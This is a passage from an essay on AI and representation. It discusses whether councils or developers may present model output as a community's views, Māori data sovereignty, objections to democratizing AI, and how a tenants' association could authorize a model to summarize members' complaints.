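- **Authorization:** The group must have authorized the representative, or be such that it would. The council can find this out reliably only by asking the tenants, and it could ask them about the flats at the same time.
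- **No standing objection:** If there is a presumption against giving someone the role, the audience must have a good answer to it. Salkin describes a strong presumption against outsiders who speak for a group without deferring to it, if the group's oppressors used to claim that its members could not govern themselves. An outsider can overcome it only by having the group's authorization and staying in conversation with its members.

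Salkin devised the test for human representatives, so the council could reply that it uses the chatbot as a source of information, like a survey. That reply is fair if officials use the output to prepare questions for a meeting with tenants, but not if the minutes record that "Somali tenants support the plan". In the second case, the council has treated the output as the tenants' own statement, even if the chatbot produced the same output in both.

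An official can benefit from presenting unsuitable people as a group's representatives. In January 1956, Montgomery's mayor met three little-known Black ministers who did not belong to the organization that King represented. He then announced a settlement that would reserve ten front seats on each bus for white passengers and ten rear seats for Black passengers. In Salkin's reading, the mayor did not sincerely regard the ministers as representatives, but wanted others to. His plan depended on three real people, who could contradict him. An official with a chatbot can generate a hundred fictional residents who favor a plan and cannot later deny supporting it.

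### Communities that control their data

Some communities try to prevent this by deciding who may use their words. Māori data sovereignty is the principle that Māori should govern data from or about them. Te Hiku Media applies this principle through its licence, which limits its speech data to uses that benefit Māori people. A developer must ask for the recordings and explain its purpose, and Te Hiku can refuse. Annotators, by contrast, can only decline the job, and the developer can usually find someone else.

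Colonial governments often defended their rule by claiming that Indigenous peoples were unfit to govern themselves, so Salkin's presumption against outside spokespeople applies strongly in their case. A company may build an excellent speech system from public text in te reo Māori, but it would still need to defer to Māori people before claiming to speak for them.

An organisation that controls a group's data may still lack the authority to speak for the group. Suppose a radio archive holds recordings of 500 families, and a developer wants them for a chatbot that explains health services. Of these families, 300 approve and 200 object. The archive's licence may determine what the developer can legally do, but whether the archive was entitled to decide for the 200 depends on what they agreed to when they made the recordings. Even if all 500 had given the archive that power, it would have no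 authority to decide for families whose recordings it doesn't hold.

Refusal is also less effective when similar data is available elsewhere. ChatGPT already answers fluently in te reo Māori, though mainly in the form that schools and television use. A community that withholds its recordings may also go without a useful service unless it can build its own, as Te Hiku did.

Withdrawing data after training is harder still. The archive can make a developer delete its copies, but the finished model keeps much of what it learned from them. A licence that allows meaningful withdrawal would have to specify in advance whether the developer must retrain the model, stop offering it, or only leave the recordings out of the next version.

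### The case against democratizing AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that involving more people in more decisions about AI is a mistake. He gives five reasons. The demand for participation does not respond to a real need for democratic legitimacy. Participation duplicates the work of existing institutions. It takes resources, which leads to injustices of its own. Participants can overlook important moral problems. Participation is also the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. Himmelreich would rather democratize the public bodies that carry out collective decisions.

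The objection about resources is especially serious for small communities. If 20 developers each want three hours from 100 members of a community with 3,000 adults, they are asking for 6,000 hours, or two hours for every adult. People with jobs and children will tend to drop out, leaving the decisions to those with free time. One reply is that authorization doesn't require mass participation. The community could appoint a small body to deal with all 20 developers, and replace its members if they do badly.

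Participants in OpenAI's consultation ranked erotica without considering children, which illustrates the worry about moral oversights. But a company also has blind spots, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The participants might have judged better if they had heard about the risks and had time to discuss them, so the example supports improving consultations as much as it supports holding fewer of them.

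*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* gives Himmelreich's point about duplication some support. It proposes building more law into AI systems because legitimate institutions made that law. This works well where a law covers the case, as when a model screens tenants or job applicants, but few laws cover how a chatbot should describe a disputed massacre. A minority that loses every national vote on its language or religion also has reason to doubt that parliament already represents it.

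Coyne partly agrees that many decisions, such as those about tone, need no democratic approval. He adds that giving annotators authority may disperse responsibility, and that keeping developers clearly answerable for harm may be better. A contract could let a panel set a rule while leaving the developer liable for what the model does.

Himmelreich's objections are most convincing against asking everyone about everything. They don't show that a developer may speak for a group without asking it. A company that finds it too slow or expensive to get a group's authorization can describe its model accurately, for example as "trained on ratings from 300 members of this community", and make no larger claim.

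### What authorization would require

Getting permission can be fairly ordinary work if the task is narrow. Imagine a tenants' association with 400 member households from the refugee community. Its officers want to use a model to summarize members' complaints each month, and the city has agreed to treat the summary as the association's official submission. The arrangement would need at least five things:

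- **A defined constituency:** The association has a membership list, so everyone can tell whose complaints the summary covers. There is no such list for all refugees in the city, or for all speakers of African American English. An organization can authorize a model on behalf of its own members, but not on behalf of everyone who resembles them.
- **A mandate:** Members vote on what the model may do. They might let it summarize complaints but not accept a rent increase. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) would have them begin with whether to use an AI system at all, and they might decide to pay a caseworker instead.
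- **Reporting back:** Members receive each summary in their own languages before the city does, with a note of what it leaves out. Later they learn what the city did in response.
- **Contestation:** A member who thinks the summary is wrong can have an officer check it against the original complaints, and can attach a dissent. Salkin holds that informal representatives of marginalized groups must consult the people they represent, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. The officers would have to take on similar duties, since nobody can hold a model to them.
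- **Withdrawal:** Members can end the arrangement by a vote, and the city agrees to stop accepting the summaries from that day. This is much easier than removing the members' complaints from a trained model, and it doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation.

The mandate would also need renewing, because members move away and new ones join. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes something similar for whole models, with the public continually revising the principles that developers train them on. An annual vote might be enough for the association.

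Members who dislike the summaries can vote out the officers but not the developer. The officers therefore need a contract that lets them go back to the old version or change supplier if the summaries start leaving out complaints about damp after a model update.
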